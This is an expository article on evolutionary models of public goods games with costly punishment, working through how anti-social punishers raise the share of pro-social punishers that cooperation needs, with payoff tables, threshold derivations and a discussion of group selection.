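# Equilibrium selection in public goods games with costly punishment: how punishers of cooperators block punishers of defectors

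## The public goods game, punishment and stable states

In a public goods game, each player may give up some of their own resources to contribute to a good that all group members share equally. Economists run it with volunteers for real money, and evolutionary theorists build models on it, to study why people cooperate in large groups of unrelated individuals even though each would gain by leaving the work to the others. Punishment is one of the most widely proposed explanations. If enough players give up resources to harm free riders, free riding is no longer an advantage. But a population entirely of free riders is usually stable too, and equilibrium selection is the process that determines which of the two outcomes a population reaches. Cooperation is harder to establish when free riders can punish as well. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured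 populations*, built what was to their knowledge the first evolutionary model of that case in a population divided into groups.

### Why contributing does not pay

Take four players with 10 units each. Each player either puts the 10 units into a common pool or keeps them. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they paid in. What a player ends up with depends on how many of the other three contribute:

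| Other contributors | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping the 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 |

Keeping the money pays 5 units more in every row, because a contribution of 10 becomes 20 in the pool and only a quarter of that goes back to the contributor. So each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do. Yet if all four keep their money, they finish with 10 units each, instead of the 20 they would have had if everyone had contributed.

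In general, let C be the cost of a contribution, B the total benefit it produces and n the number of players in the group. A contributor gets back B/n, so contributing yields a net gain only if B/n is larger than C. In the example, B/n is 20/4 = 5, which is less than the cost of 10. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, state the same condition in terms of the multiplier: a defector always earns more than a cooperator in the same group when the multiplier is smaller than the number of players. The game is "linear" because each contribution adds the same amount to the pool however many others there are. Powers and colleagues use only linear games because in some non-linear ones cooperation survives in large, randomly formed groups without any punishment, which would leave nothing for punishment to explain.

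Real players are less selfish than the table suggests, at least at first. Perc and colleagues report in their review that people in one-shot games contribute about half of their money on average, and that the most common choices are to contribute everything or nothing. When the same game repeats, contributions usually decline. Many players are willing to cooperate with other cooperators but not with defectors, and the basic game gives them no way to treat the two differently. They can only stop contributing, which hurts everyone in the group.

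### Costly punishment and who carries it out

Punishment lets players target defectors. After contributing, players learn what each group member did and may pay to reduce someone else's payoff. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that players punished free riders heavily, even though punishing was costly and brought them no material benefit. The punishment was heavier the further a free rider fell below the group's standard.

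Whether punishment deters defection depends on how many players punish. Suppose that in the example a punisher can spend 1 unit to reduce another player's payoff by 4, and that three players contribute while the fourth does not. Before punishment, the defector has 25 units and each contributor has 15. If all three contributors punish, they drop to 14 each and the defector drops to 13, which is less than the 20 the defector would have earned by contributing. If only one punishes, the defector keeps 21 and is still better off than by contributing.

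A pro-social punisher contributes and pays to harm players who don't, while an anti-social punisher contributes nothing and pays to harm players who do. Suppose one contributor is in a group with three anti-social punishers, with the same punishment cost and harm as before. The contributor gets 5 back from the pool and loses 12 to punishment, ending with −7, while each punisher ends with 14. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, note that some anti-social punishment is retaliation for earlier punishment and some has no retaliatory motive. The models include the cost and harm of punishment but don't require a motive.

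Powers and colleagues model four strategies: pro-social punishers, anti-social punishers, and cooperators and defectors who never punish. Punishing costs the punisher K and harms the target by P. Let y be the share of the group that contributes, whether or not they punish, x_p the share of pro-social punishers, and x_a the share of anti-social punishers. The payoffs are as follows.

| Strategy | Pays to harm | Payoff |
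|---|---|---|
| Non-punishing cooperator | nobody | 1 + By − C − P·x_a |
| Non-punishing defector | nobody | 1 + By − P·x_p |
| Pro-social punisher | all who did not contribute | 1 + By − C − K(1 − y) − P·x_a |
| Anti-social punisher | all who contributed | 1 + By − Ky − P·x_p |

The 1 is what an individual earns without any social interaction. Everyone also receives By, an equal share of the pool. The rest of each formula is what an individual using that strategy gives up and the harm they suffer. Harm depends on the share of punishers in the group, not their number, because the model assumes that each punisher must spread a fixed amount of time and energy over all available targets. K and P are the same for both kinds of punisher, so neither has a built-in advantage.

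The first and third rows also show the best-known weakness of punishment. A non-punishing cooperator gets the same benefits as a pro-social punisher but avoids the cost K(1 − y). In the numerical example with a single punisher, the two other contributors finish with 15 units each and the punisher with 14. Such players are called second-order free riders because they benefit from others' punishing without doing any themselves. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, point out that punishment is itself a public good, so it invites the same free riding as contributing does. Players could also punish those who fail to punish, but then someone would have to punish those who neglect that duty, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd doubt that people behave this way.

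Second-order free riding also affects anti-social punishers. A defector who does not punish still benefits when anti-social punishment holds cooperators down, and saves Ky. Second-order free riding therefore weakens both kinds of punishment, and it is not clear in advance which it weakens more.

### Selection and stable states

In evolutionary models, strategies with higher payoffs become more common, and players need not calculate. In the model of Powers and colleagues, offspring inherit their parent's strategy, and in each generation a strategy with payoff w adds w new individuals for every existing one. Their main simulations use B = 0.9, C = 0.1, K = 0.1 and P = 0.5, which are enough to follow a generation by hand.

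Suppose a large group starts with 100 pro-social punishers and 100 non-punishing defectors. The defectors' payoff is 1.2 and the punishers' is 1.3, so the group grows to 220 defectors and 230 punishers, and the punishers' share rises from 50% to about 51%. If the group instead starts with 20 punishers and 80 defectors, the defectors' payoff is 1.08 and the punishers' is 1.00, so the punishers' share falls from 20% to about 19%. Both strategies grow in both cases, but their shares change because their payoffs differ.

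Imitation leads to much the same dynamics and is often a more natural interpretation when the players are people. In Szolnoki and Perc's model, a player compares payoffs with a randomly chosen neighbour and is more likely to copy the neighbour's strategy the further ahead the neighbour is. The probability of copying is 50% at equal payoffs and, with the amount of noise they use, about 88% if the neighbour is one unit ahead and 12% if the neighbour is one unit behind, so players sometimes copy a worse strategy by mistake. In Henrich and Boyd's model, players also tend to copy whatever most people do.

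The two hand-worked generations moved in opposite directions because each strategy does better the more common it is. As punishers multiply there are fewer defectors to punish, which lowers the punishers' costs, and each remaining defector suffers more. Somewhere between 20% and 50% the two payoffs must be equal. With these values the crossing lies at one third, for reasons that the next section derives. The whole range then looks like this:

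all defectors ← fewer than a third punish | more than a third punish → all pro-social punishers

The two ends are stable states, meaning population compositions to which selection returns the population after a small disturbance. A few punishers added to a population of defectors dwindle, as do a few defectors added to a population of punishers. The basin of attraction of a stable state is the set of starting compositions from which selection leads to it, which here is everything on its side of the bar. The bar marks the threshold share, above which selection favours a strategy. A population exactly at the bar stays there if undisturbed, but the slightest disturbance sends it towards one end, so this composition is not a stable state.

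With all four strategies present, the boundary of a basin is a surface instead of a point, so the number of pro-social punishers needed depends on what the rest of the population does, especially on how many of the defectors punish.

### Equilibrium selection

Game theorists encountered the problem of multiple stable outcomes well before they applied it to punishment. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, and many games have more than one. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) explain in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that when each player would lose by making such a change, even the strictest tests of rationality rule out none of these equilibria. Selecting one requires a further principle.

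In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing among equilibria. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone. Risk dominance selects the one that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. The standard illustration is the stag hunt, in which a hunter can catch hares alone or join a partner in hunting a stag. Suppose hunting hares yields 0.7 for certain, while hunting the stag yields 1 if both hunters do it and nothing to a hunter who does it alone. Both hunting the stag is payoff dominant. But joining the hunt is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the partner is at least 70% likely to join, so hunting hares is risk dominant. In a large population whose members meet in random pairs, the basin of hare hunting contains every state in which fewer than 70% hunt stags.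 In a game with two players and two strategies like this one, the risk-dominant state has the larger basin.

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance precedence over risk dominance. Van Damme and Carlsson are not persuaded that individuals can rely on this kind of collective rationality. They ask whether a reader would take a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger takes a similar bet but loses $90,000 if the stranger declines.

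In larger groups, the risk-dominant equilibrium also need not have the larger basin, which matters here because public goods games rarely have only two players. Suppose that a hunt needs all three hunters and that hares bring 0.35. Hunting stags is then risk-dominant by Harsanyi and Selten's definition, as it is for any hare payoff below about 0.38. But in a population that forms random groups of three, hunting stags does better than hunting hares only if more than 59% of the population already hunts stags, so hunting hares has the larger basin. Van Damme and Carlsson compare four selection theories, which agree for two players but generally give four different answers for more.

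Evolutionary theorists mostly ask instead which state a population reaches from a given start. In the example with punishers and defectors, each member of a population of pro-social punishers earns 1.8 and each member of a population of defectors earns 1, so everyone is better off in the cooperative state. That state also has the larger basin, two thirds of the range. But a population that starts with one quarter punishers and three quarters defectors has too few punishers to reach the threshold, so selection still takes it to defection. Changing the outcome requires a different start, a different threshold, or some process beyond selection within a single well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to interact with everyone else.

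### Spreading when rare and lasting when common

Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, treat two questions about punishment as separate difficulties, since answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether pro-social punishers can spread when they are rare, and the second is whether they can persist, or grow further, once they are common.

In a large population of defectors, with the values used above, a lone pro-social punisher bears the costs of contributing and of punishing practically everyone, and earns 0.8 while the defectors earn 1. Theorists have proposed several ways that punishers could spread from such low numbers. They may take over a single small group by chance, build a reputation, or punish only when enough others will join in. Players may also be free to stay out of the game. Powers and colleagues study maintenance rather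 than this initial spread, and their main simulations begin with each of the four strategies at 25%.

When punishers are common and defectors are gone, there is nobody to punish, so punishers and non-punishing cooperators earn the same and selection favours neither. Powers and colleagues simulated a well-mixed population of 500 that started with only pro-social punishers, where each individual had a 1% chance per cycle of mutating to another strategy. Non-punishing cooperators drifted towards half the population. By then punishment was too rare to deter defection, and defectors took over. This collapse did not depend on anti-social punishment.

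Henrich and Boyd's possible remedy is a slight tendency to copy the majority. When nearly everyone cooperates, the only defections are occasional mistakes, so a punisher's payoff is only slightly lower than a second-order free rider's, and the tendency can outweigh the difference. On a scale from 0, where people copy only success, to 1, where they copy only the majority, the tendency has to exceed roughly the error rate multiplied by K/P. If people err once in a hundred times and K is a fifth of P, the threshold is about 0.002. The remedy works only if punishment is already common, because copying the majority works against any rare behavior.

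Most early models of punishment in groups allowed only cooperators to punish and only defectors to be punished. In public goods games across sixteen participant pools, however, players widely punished contributors as well. According to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), when evolutionary models include the full set of punishment strategies, punishment can stop benefiting cooperation altogether. Anti-social punishers reduce the payoff from contributing and retaliate against pro-social punishers. They can therefore raise the share of pro-social punishers needed for cooperation, so a population that would have reached the cooperative state under the older assumption may end in defection.

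## Stable states with and without punishers of cooperators

In one large well-mixed group, comparing the payoff formulas in pairs gives the share of pro-social punishers that cooperation needs. The baseline of 1 and the equal share of the pool, By, appear in all four formulas, so they cancel in every comparison, leaving only the costs players pay and the harm they suffer.

### Pro-social punishers against non-punishing defectors

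Suppose that a share x of the group are pro-social punishers and the rest are defectors who never punish. A punisher gives up C to contribute and K(1 − x) to punish the defectors. A defector pays for nothing but loses Px to the punishers. Selection therefore favours the punishers when

Px > C + K(1 − x), or equivalently x > (C + K)/(P + K).

Powers and colleagues use C = 0.1, K = 0.1 and P = 0.5 in their main simulations, which gives a threshold of 0.2/0.6, or one third. At that share, a punisher loses 0.1 by contributing and about 0.067 by punishing, while a defector loses about 0.167, so the two earn the same.

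The cooperative end of the range is stable only if P is larger than C, because a lone defector saves C and loses P when everyone else punishes. The other end is stable as long as contributing or punishing has any cost. When both ends are stable, the punishers have the larger basin of attraction if P exceeds 2C + K. They have it here, since P is 0.5 and 2C + K is 0.3.

Recent models have the same structure. In *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026), a well-mixed population always ends in defection if punishment is weak and the multiplier on contributions is small. If punishment is strong enough or the multiplier is large enough, there are two stable states with an unstable point between them, and cooperation succeeds only if the initial share of cooperators is above that point.

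In a large group, the threshold does not depend on the benefit B. In a small group it does, because a contributor gets back a noticeable part of their own contribution. If members of a large group contribute C to a ritual that benefits nobody, so that B is zero, and punish anyone who stays away, the threshold is therefore still one third. Once everyone attends and punishes, each member earns 0.9, which is less than the 1 they would each earn if nobody attended or punished. But a member who stops attending earns only 0.5, so the ritual continues.

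### Cooperation "or anything else"

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson reached this conclusion in general form in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, describe two models that Boyd and Richerson developed. The phrase "or anything else" refers to the model in which punishers target both defectors and cooperators who fail to punish. This removes the advantage of second-order free riding, because a player who contributes without punishing is now punished too. When nearly everyone follows such a rule and punishment does enough harm, a player who breaks any part of the rule does worse than one who obeys it, whatever the rule requires.

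If punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, it cannot by itself explain why groups settle on useful behaviour. According to Krasnow and colleagues, this problem led theorists to build many models of cultural selection, in which groups with better norms outcompete the rest.

Punishing non-punishers may not work so well. Krasnow and colleagues question whether real people do it, as Henrich and Boyd did. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, point out that once nobody defects, a cooperator who would punish looks exactly like one who would not, so even this rule cannot stop non-punishing cooperators from becoming common by chance.

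Boyd and Richerson's other model has no such rule. Defectors respond to punishment by contributing in later rounds, and a punisher shares in what they contribute. If that gain exceeds the private cost of punishing, punishers can spread even when they are rare. As punishers become common, non-punishing cooperators do better than they do, because they share the extra contributions without the cost of punishing. Defectors do well among cooperators who don't punish them. The population settles into a mixture of punishers, non-punishing cooperators and defectors.

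Theorists interpret that mixture differently. Henrich and Boyd emphasise that punishment cannot exceed a modest frequency in it. Krasnow and colleagues reply, in effect, that the amount of cooperation matters more than the number of punishers. Both kinds of cooperator contribute, and so do many defectors after being punished, so a mixture with few punishers could still be highly cooperative. *When Punishment Pays* reports a similar result for repeated games, where cooperation backed by punishment could spread from low numbers and last, without punishers having to reach a critical frequency.

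The threshold of one third therefore depends on the assumption that punishment harms its targets without changing what they do. Powers and colleagues assume this because individuals in their model keep the strategy they inherit. It isn't obvious whether this assumption or the opposite one fits people better. Targets of punishment often change their behaviour. But the review article *Punishment* notes that people in laboratory games also pay to punish when they will never meet the target again, or when others share the benefit, so they can't be punishing for a direct return in those games. One possible explanation is that human psychology evolved in settings where such encounters were rarer.

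Krasnow and colleagues studied the response to punishment further in simulations with groups of 5 to 25 agents. Each agent had an inherited probability, from 0% to 100%, of punishing a defector. Once punished, an agent contributed whenever its punisher was present. In some runs, agents also moved between groups, so punishers kept meeting defectors they had not yet taught to contribute. Cooperation and punishment evolved without selection between groups. However, agents could not punish cooperators, so the simulations don't show what would happen if defectors could use punishment to teach cooperators to stop contributing.

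### When anyone can punish anyone

Models still commonly leave out the punishment of cooperators. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), for example, adds only one kind of punisher to the usual cooperators and defectors, one who contributes and fines every defector in the group. Punishment in this model can therefore only make defecting less attractive.

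With the full set of four strategies, punishment pulls in both directions. Consider two players who never punish, one a cooperator and the other a defector. The cooperator pays C and loses P·x_a to anti-social punishers, and the defector loses P·x_p to pro-social punishers. The cooperator earns more when

P(x_p − x_a) > C.

Only the difference between the two shares of punishers matters. With the values above, C/P is 0.2, so the share of pro-social punishers must exceed the share of anti-social punishers by more than 20 percentage points.

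If the shares of pro-social and anti-social punishers are equal, the incentive to contribute is the same as if nobody punished. Suppose half of a large group cooperates, half defects and nobody punishes. A cooperator earns 1.35 and a defector 1.45. Now let 45% of the group be pro-social punishers and 45% anti-social punishers, with 5% each of non-punishing cooperators and defectors. The non-punishing cooperator earns 1.125 and the non-punishing defector 1.225. Everyone earns less than in the first group, but contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 in both.

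Second-order free riders save K(1 − y) if they cooperate and Ky if they defect, where y is again the share of the group that contributes. With K = 0.1, if 90% of the group contributes, pro-social punishment costs 0.01 and anti-social punishment 0.09. If only 10% contributes, the figures are reversed. Each kind of punishment therefore costs least where most players already behave as the punishers want, and most where it would have to change the most behaviour. Szolnoki and Perc stress the cost of anti-social punishment because, in their model of players with fixed neighbours, it lets non-punishing defectors outcompete anti-social punishers.

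### Thresholds against anti-social punishers

Non-punishing cooperators have almost no chance against anti-social punishers in a large group. Let x be the cooperators' share. A cooperator pays C and loses P(1 − x), while an anti-social punisher spends Kx on punishing. Cooperators do better only if

x > (C + P)/(P + K).

With the values used here, the right-hand side is 0.6/0.6 = 1, so cooperators never do better than anti-social punishers. At best they tie, when anti-social punishers are vanishingly rare. A single anti-social punisher in a large cooperative group saves 0.1 by not contributing and spends 0.1 on punishing everybody else. A non-punishing defector would save 0.1 and spend nothing, so punishing is a disadvantage at first. It stops being one as anti-social punishers become more common. When they make up half the group, a cooperator earns 1.10 and an anti-social punisher 1.40, a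 lead of 0.30, compared with 0.10 for ordinary defectors. Cooperators can resist a few anti-social punishers only if punishing costs more than contributing (K > C).

Pro-social punishers can fight back. In a group made up only of pro-social and anti-social punishers, each player punishes everyone on the other side. If pro-social punishers have share x, each of them pays C to contribute and bears (P + K)(1 − x) from the fighting, partly as harm and partly as the cost of punishing. Each anti-social punisher bears (P + K)x. Pro-social punishers are therefore favoured when

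x > (C + P + K)/(2(P + K)), which equals 1/2 + C/(2(P + K)).

Apart from the cost of contributing, C, the two sides are evenly matched, so the larger side would win if C were zero. If C is positive, the anti-social punishers have the larger basin of attraction, whatever the other values are. Here, punishers of defectors win only if their share starts above 0.7/1.2 = 7/12, or about 58%.

These are the large-group limits of the thresholds that Powers and colleagues derive for pairs of strategies:

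| Contest | Contributors are favoured if their share exceeds | With C = K = 0.1, P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-punishing cooperators against non-punishing defectors | no share is large enough | none |
| Pro-social punishers against non-punishing defectors | (C + K)/(P + K) | 1/3 |
| Non-punishing cooperators against anti-social punishers | (C + P)/(P + K) | 1 |
| Pro-social punishers against anti-social punishers | (C + P + K)/(2(P + K)) | 7/12 |

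The two remaining pairings, of each kind of punisher with its non-punishing counterpart, are ties because neither contains anybody to punish.

If half the population are pro-social punishers and the other half are non-punishing defectors, the punishers earn 1.30 and the defectors 1.20, and selection leads to cooperation. If the other half are instead anti-social punishers, their punishment lowers their own payoffs by 0.05 each and those of the pro-social punishers by 0.25 each. The pro-social punishers then earn 1.05 and the anti-social punishers 1.15, and selection leads to defection.

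The exchange becomes less favourable to anti-social punishers as pro-social punishers become more common, because each anti-social punisher then has to pay to punish more targets and has fewer allies. The following table shows how much more a pro-social punisher earns than each kind of opponent.

| Share of pro-social punishers | Lead over non-punishing defectors | Lead over anti-social punishers |
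|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −0.05 | −0.40 |
| 1/3 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 7/12 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 5/6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| almost 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

When pro-social punishers make up more than five sixths of the population, anti-social punishers die out faster than ordinary defectors do. When pro-social punishers are less common, anti-social punishers shrink the set of starting points from which the population reaches a state where nearly everybody is a pro-social punisher.

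### How the thresholds depend on the cost and harm of punishment

As punishment becomes more effective (as P grows), the threshold against non-punishing defectors falls towards zero, but the threshold against anti-social punishers never falls below one half, because both sides can use the more harmful punishment equally.

| Values, with C = 0.1 | Threshold against non-punishing defectors | Threshold against anti-social punishers |
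|---|---|---|
| K = 0.1, P = 0.2 | 67% | 67% |
| K = 0.1, P = 0.5 | 33% | 58% |
| K = 0.1, P = 1 | 18% | 55% |
| K = 0, P = 0.5 | 20% | 60% |
| K = 0.3, P = 0.5 | 50% | 56% |

The two thresholds are equal in the first row. In general, anti-social punishers are harder to overcome than non-punishing defectors only if P is larger than C + K. If P is smaller, anti-social punishers lose more by punishing, at the threshold, than the extra harm they do to the other side.

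Lowering K, the cost of punishing one person, lowers the threshold against non-punishing defectors, as one would expect, but slightly raises the threshold against anti-social punishers. Near the latter threshold, pro-social punishers are in the majority, so each anti-social punisher has more people to punish than each pro-social punisher does, and therefore saves more when K falls.

A model in which defectors cannot punish can thus misleadingly suggest that more effective or less costly punishment lets cooperation spread from ever smaller initial groups of pro-social punishers. When defectors can punish too, pro-social punishers still need a majority in the contest between the two sides.

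### The published figure of 5/12

In explaining their simulations, Powers and colleagues misstate the boundary for a group founded only by pro-social and anti-social punishers. They write that it lies at one minus (C + K + P)/(2(P + K)), which gives 5/12, about 42%, but their equation 19 for the same contest gives 7/12. The payoffs confirm the equation. When 5/12 of the group are pro-social punishers and 7/12 are anti-social punishers, the pro-social punishers earn 0.925 and the anti-social punishers 1.125, so the share of pro-social punishers falls. When 7/12 are pro-social punishers, both types earn 1.175. The printed figure is the share of anti-social punishers at the boundary.

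They also report checking the 5/12 figure numerically in groups with all four strategies, where the three strategies other than pro-social punishment start equally common. The figure is roughly correct for that different mixture. Iterating the payoff equations generation by generation ends in defection if pro-social punishers start at 40% and each of the others at 20%, but in cooperation if pro-social punishers start at 41%.

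At the 40% start, P(x_p − x_a) happens to equal C exactly, so non-punishing cooperators and non-punishing defectors start with equal payoffs. Anti-social punishers decline first, since they have the most targets, and the share of contributors rises slowly from 60% to about 62% over several dozen generations. But non-punishing cooperators are also replacing pro-social punishers. By the time pro-social punishers have fallen to a little over a quarter of the population, their lead over anti-social punishers is below 20 percentage points. Defection then becomes advantageous again, and cooperation collapses.

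The boundary is lower than 7/12 in the mixture because only a third of the other players are anti-social punishers, and another third already contribute. A fair comparison replaces those anti-social punishers with non-punishing defectors and changes nothing else. Iterating the equations then puts the boundary between 30% and 33%. Anti-social punishers therefore raise the share needed by about 10 percentage points in the four-way mixture and by 25 points in the contest between two strategies. The misprint makes the second figure too low, at about 8 points, but doesn't change the direction of the effect or the paper's argument.

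### Simulations of a well-mixed population

The equations so far contain no mutation. The well-mixed simulations by Powers and colleagues include mutation at a rate of 1%, split evenly among the other three strategies.

When all four strategies started at 25%, cooperation disappeared except for the few contributors that mutation kept reintroducing. Defectors had the advantage from the first generation because the two kinds of punishment cancelled out. Non-punishing defectors earned 1.325, anti-social punishers 1.275, non-punishing cooperators 1.225 and pro-social punishers 1.175, so even defectors who punished earned more than cooperators who didn't.

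In this case, cooperation would be lost even without anti-social punishers, only more slowly. If non-punishing defectors replace them, so that half the population defects without punishing, contributors and defectors both earn 1.325 on average in the first generation. But contributors who punish earn less than those who don't, so punishment becomes rarer, and defectors earn more than contributors from the next generation on.

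After cooperation disappeared, anti-social punishers settled at around 40% of the population. If punishing had not lowered their payoff, mutation would have kept them and the non-punishing defectors at about half each. A rough calculation reproduces the shortfall. Mutation keeps about 4% of the population contributing, and punishing those few lowers an anti-social punisher's payoff by about 0.004 units per generation, which slows their growth by about 0.2% relative to non-punishing defectors. The chance of mutating from one kind of defector to the other is only a third of 1%, so even this small disadvantage can keep the two shares noticeably apart.

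Powers and colleagues conclude that anti-social punishment plays no selective role in a well-mixed population. This fits the two starting points they simulated but is too strong as a general statement, because whether cooperation survives in a population that starts half pro-social can depend on whether the other half punishes. The anti-social punishers left after cooperation collapses also make it harder to recover. Suppose pro-social punishers enter a population where 40% of the defectors punish. The pro-social punishers would have to make up half of the combined population to earn as much as the non-punishing defectors. If none of the defectors punished, a third would be enough.

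The other simulation began with only pro-social punishers, and cooperation collapsed. Pro-social punishment would have remained stable if mutation had produced only the two kinds of defector. According to Powers and colleagues, non-punishing cooperators rose towards half the population, as one would expect if punishing and not punishing were equally good. But that equality alone would not have brought cooperation down, because with half the population still punishing and hardly any anti-social punishers, a defector would lose about 0.25 and save only 0.1.

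The steady supply of defectors provides the extra push. If 10% of the population does not contribute at any given time, each punisher loses 0.01 per generation that a non-punishing cooperator keeps. This loss is also small, but it is about as strong as mutation, so it pushes the punishers' share below half. With fewer punishers, selection removes defectors more slowly, so they accumulate and each punisher loses even more. This continues until pro-social punishers no longer have the 20-point lead that makes contributing worthwhile.

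*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) uses a model to show that this outcome is not inevitable in a well-mixed population, even when defectors can punish. In the model, cooperators could pay into a fund for punishing defectors, and defectors into a fund for punishing cooperators. Part of each fund could also go toward punishing players on the same side who had not paid in. Players formed random groups of nine, and all strategies started equally common, as in the simulation by Powers and colleagues.

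When the funds spent little on second-order free riders, neither kind of punishment survived. When they spent more and punishment was effective enough, punishers took over the population. Anti-social punishers won when the multiplier applied to contributions was low, and pro-social punishers won when it was higher, including at values where cooperation without punishment would have failed. Punishment failed again when the funds spent almost everything on second-order free riders, because defectors then went nearly unharmed. Punishing non-punishers, which Boyd and Richerson used to stabilise "anything else", can therefore protect either kind of punishment from second-order free riding, but it does not by itself favour cooperation.

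## How competition between groups selects a stable state

Punishment can hold a population in a good state or a bad one, and within a single well-mixed population no process favours the better state because it is better. But if a population consists of many groups in different stable states, the groups in the better state may outcompete and replace the rest, as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed in *Group Selection Among Alternative Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (1990).

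### How groups stay different

In a population of many large groups, some groups may consist of pro-social punishers and others of non-punishing defectors. Both states are stable, so selection within each group works against a few newcomers of the other kind and preserves the differences between groups.

Cooperative groups produce more, so they may fail less often, win more conflicts, or send more settlers to places that other groups have left empty. If the settlers in each place come mostly from one group, the new group starts in the same stable state as the group they came from. Selection within the new group keeps it there, so the cooperative state spreads from group to group.

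Cooperation without punishment (plain altruism) lacks this protection. The table below shows how one generation of selection affects newcomers who make up 5% of a large group, with B = 0.9, C = K = 0.1 and P = 0.5 as before.

| Existing members | Newcomers | Newcomers' share one generation later |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-social punishers | Non-punishing defectors | 4.4% |
| Non-punishing defectors | Pro-social punishers | 4.6% |
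| Non-punishing cooperators | Non-punishing defectors | 5.2% |

In the third group, defectors would make up half the members after about 80 generations. A group of altruists has to outcompete other groups before defectors take it over. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, simulated this competition with a ring of groups, each containing about 100 individuals. Selection within groups always pushed cooperation towards zero, and cooperation survived only if the splitting and extinction of groups counteracted it strongly enough. Cooperation reached higher levels when groups competed with their neighbours than when they competed with the whole population.

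Groups of altruists differ from other groups mainly by chance, so the differences are small when groups are large. When there are several stable states, selection within groups produces and maintains the differences. Boyd and Richerson found that competition between groups could therefore spread the better state even if groups were very large, migration was substantial, and the members of a failed group merely scattered. This result requires that enough of a new group's founders come from a single surviving group, and that selection within groups be strong compared with migration.

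The same payoffs illustrate the second requirement. A large cooperative group stays cooperative as long as non-punishing defectors replace less than about 2.7% of it each generation. A group of defectors has a smaller basin of attraction, so it can withstand a steady inflow of pro-social punishers only up to about 0.8% per generation. A larger inflow would convert it to cooperation without any conflict between groups.

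### Simulations of conflict between groups

Boyd, Richerson, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles applied the argument to punishment in *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003). They simulated 128 groups and varied group size between sets of runs. One group started with only pro-social punishers and the other 127 with only defectors. In the notation used here, C and K were both 0.2 and P was 0.8, so pro-social punishers did better than defectors in a large group if they made up more than 40% of it.

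In each period, players compared their payoff with another player's and tended to copy whoever had earned more. The other player came from their own group 99% of the time and from another group 1%. The groups also formed random pairs, and each pair had a 1.5% chance of a conflict, in which the winner replaced the loser with a copy of itself. Each group was therefore replaced about once every 133 periods on average. The group with more cooperators was more likely to win. For example, a group with 80% cooperators beat a group with 20% four times out of five.

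Without punishment, conflict maintained high levels of cooperation only in quite small groups, but with punishment it did so in substantially larger ones. If nobody punishes, a contributor always earns 0.2 less than a defector in the same group, and conflicts were too rare to make up for this constant loss in large groups. If 2% of a group defects, a pro-social punisher earns only 0.004 less than a non-punishing cooperator, which conflicts could make up for. Groups in which non-punishing cooperators had become common were more likely to let in defectors and then lose to groups that still punished.

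More copying between groups sharply reduced cooperation, as Boyd and Richerson's earlier argument predicts. Cooney (2024) summarises the other patterns in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model*. Cooperation increased with the harm of punishment and the frequency of conflict, and decreased with the cost of punishing. It was also harder to maintain if punishers incurred a fixed cost whether or not anyone defected, because their disadvantage then doesn't shrink as defectors become rare.

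### When stronger punishment lowers the average payoff

Cooney recast the 2003 model as equations for the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large groups. The equations track the share of groups with each composition. Selection within groups shifts these compositions gradually, while each conflict replaces the losing group's composition with a copy of the winner's. When conflict outcomes depend on the groups' shares of pro-social punishers, the results resemble those of the simulations.

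They are more surprising when the outcome depends on average payoffs. As punishment becomes more harmful, the long-run average payoff of the whole population can fall before it rises. The average payoff within a single group suggests why. If a share x of a group are pro-social punishers and the rest are non-punishing defectors, the average is

1 + (B − C)x − (P + K)x(1 − x).

The last term is what the group loses through punishment. It is zero when everyone behaves the same way and largest when the group is evenly split. With the usual values, a group in which a quarter of the members are punishers has an average payoff of about 1.09, compared with 1 for a group of defectors. If P doubles from 0.5 to 1, the average drops to 0.99, slightly below that of the defectors. A group made up entirely of pro-social punishers earns 1.8 at either value of P.

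More harmful punishment makes mixed groups poorer and less likely to win conflicts, but it also makes defecting less attractive within groups. At intermediate strengths there are probably still many mixed groups, so the losses from punishment outweigh the benefit of deterring defectors. Once punishment is strong enough to leave few defectors, it is rarely used.

Cooney also found that raising the cost of punishing could increase the share of punishers, although the average payoff fell. This may have a similar explanation. A higher K lowers the payoffs of mixed groups but not those of uniform groups, so groups made up almost entirely of punishers gain a larger advantage in conflicts. Adding non-punishing cooperators to the simulations had little effect on the collective outcome.

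### Group selection or relatedness

Some biologists doubt that competition between groups best explains the results of such models. In *Strong Reciprocity or Strong Ferocity?*, Lehmann, Rousset and colleagues (2007) analysed a population of many groups without conflict between them. Individuals could help other members of their group and punish those who did not help. Some of their offspring moved to other groups, and the rest competed for a limited number of places in the group where they were born.

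In this setting, group members are often related. Relatedness, R, measures how much more likely two members of the same group are to have inherited a behaviour from a common ancestor than two members of different groups. The ancestor can be cultural, such as a shared teacher. If helping and punishing are always inherited together, pro-social punishers can spread from very low numbers when

R(P + 2K + C) > C + K.

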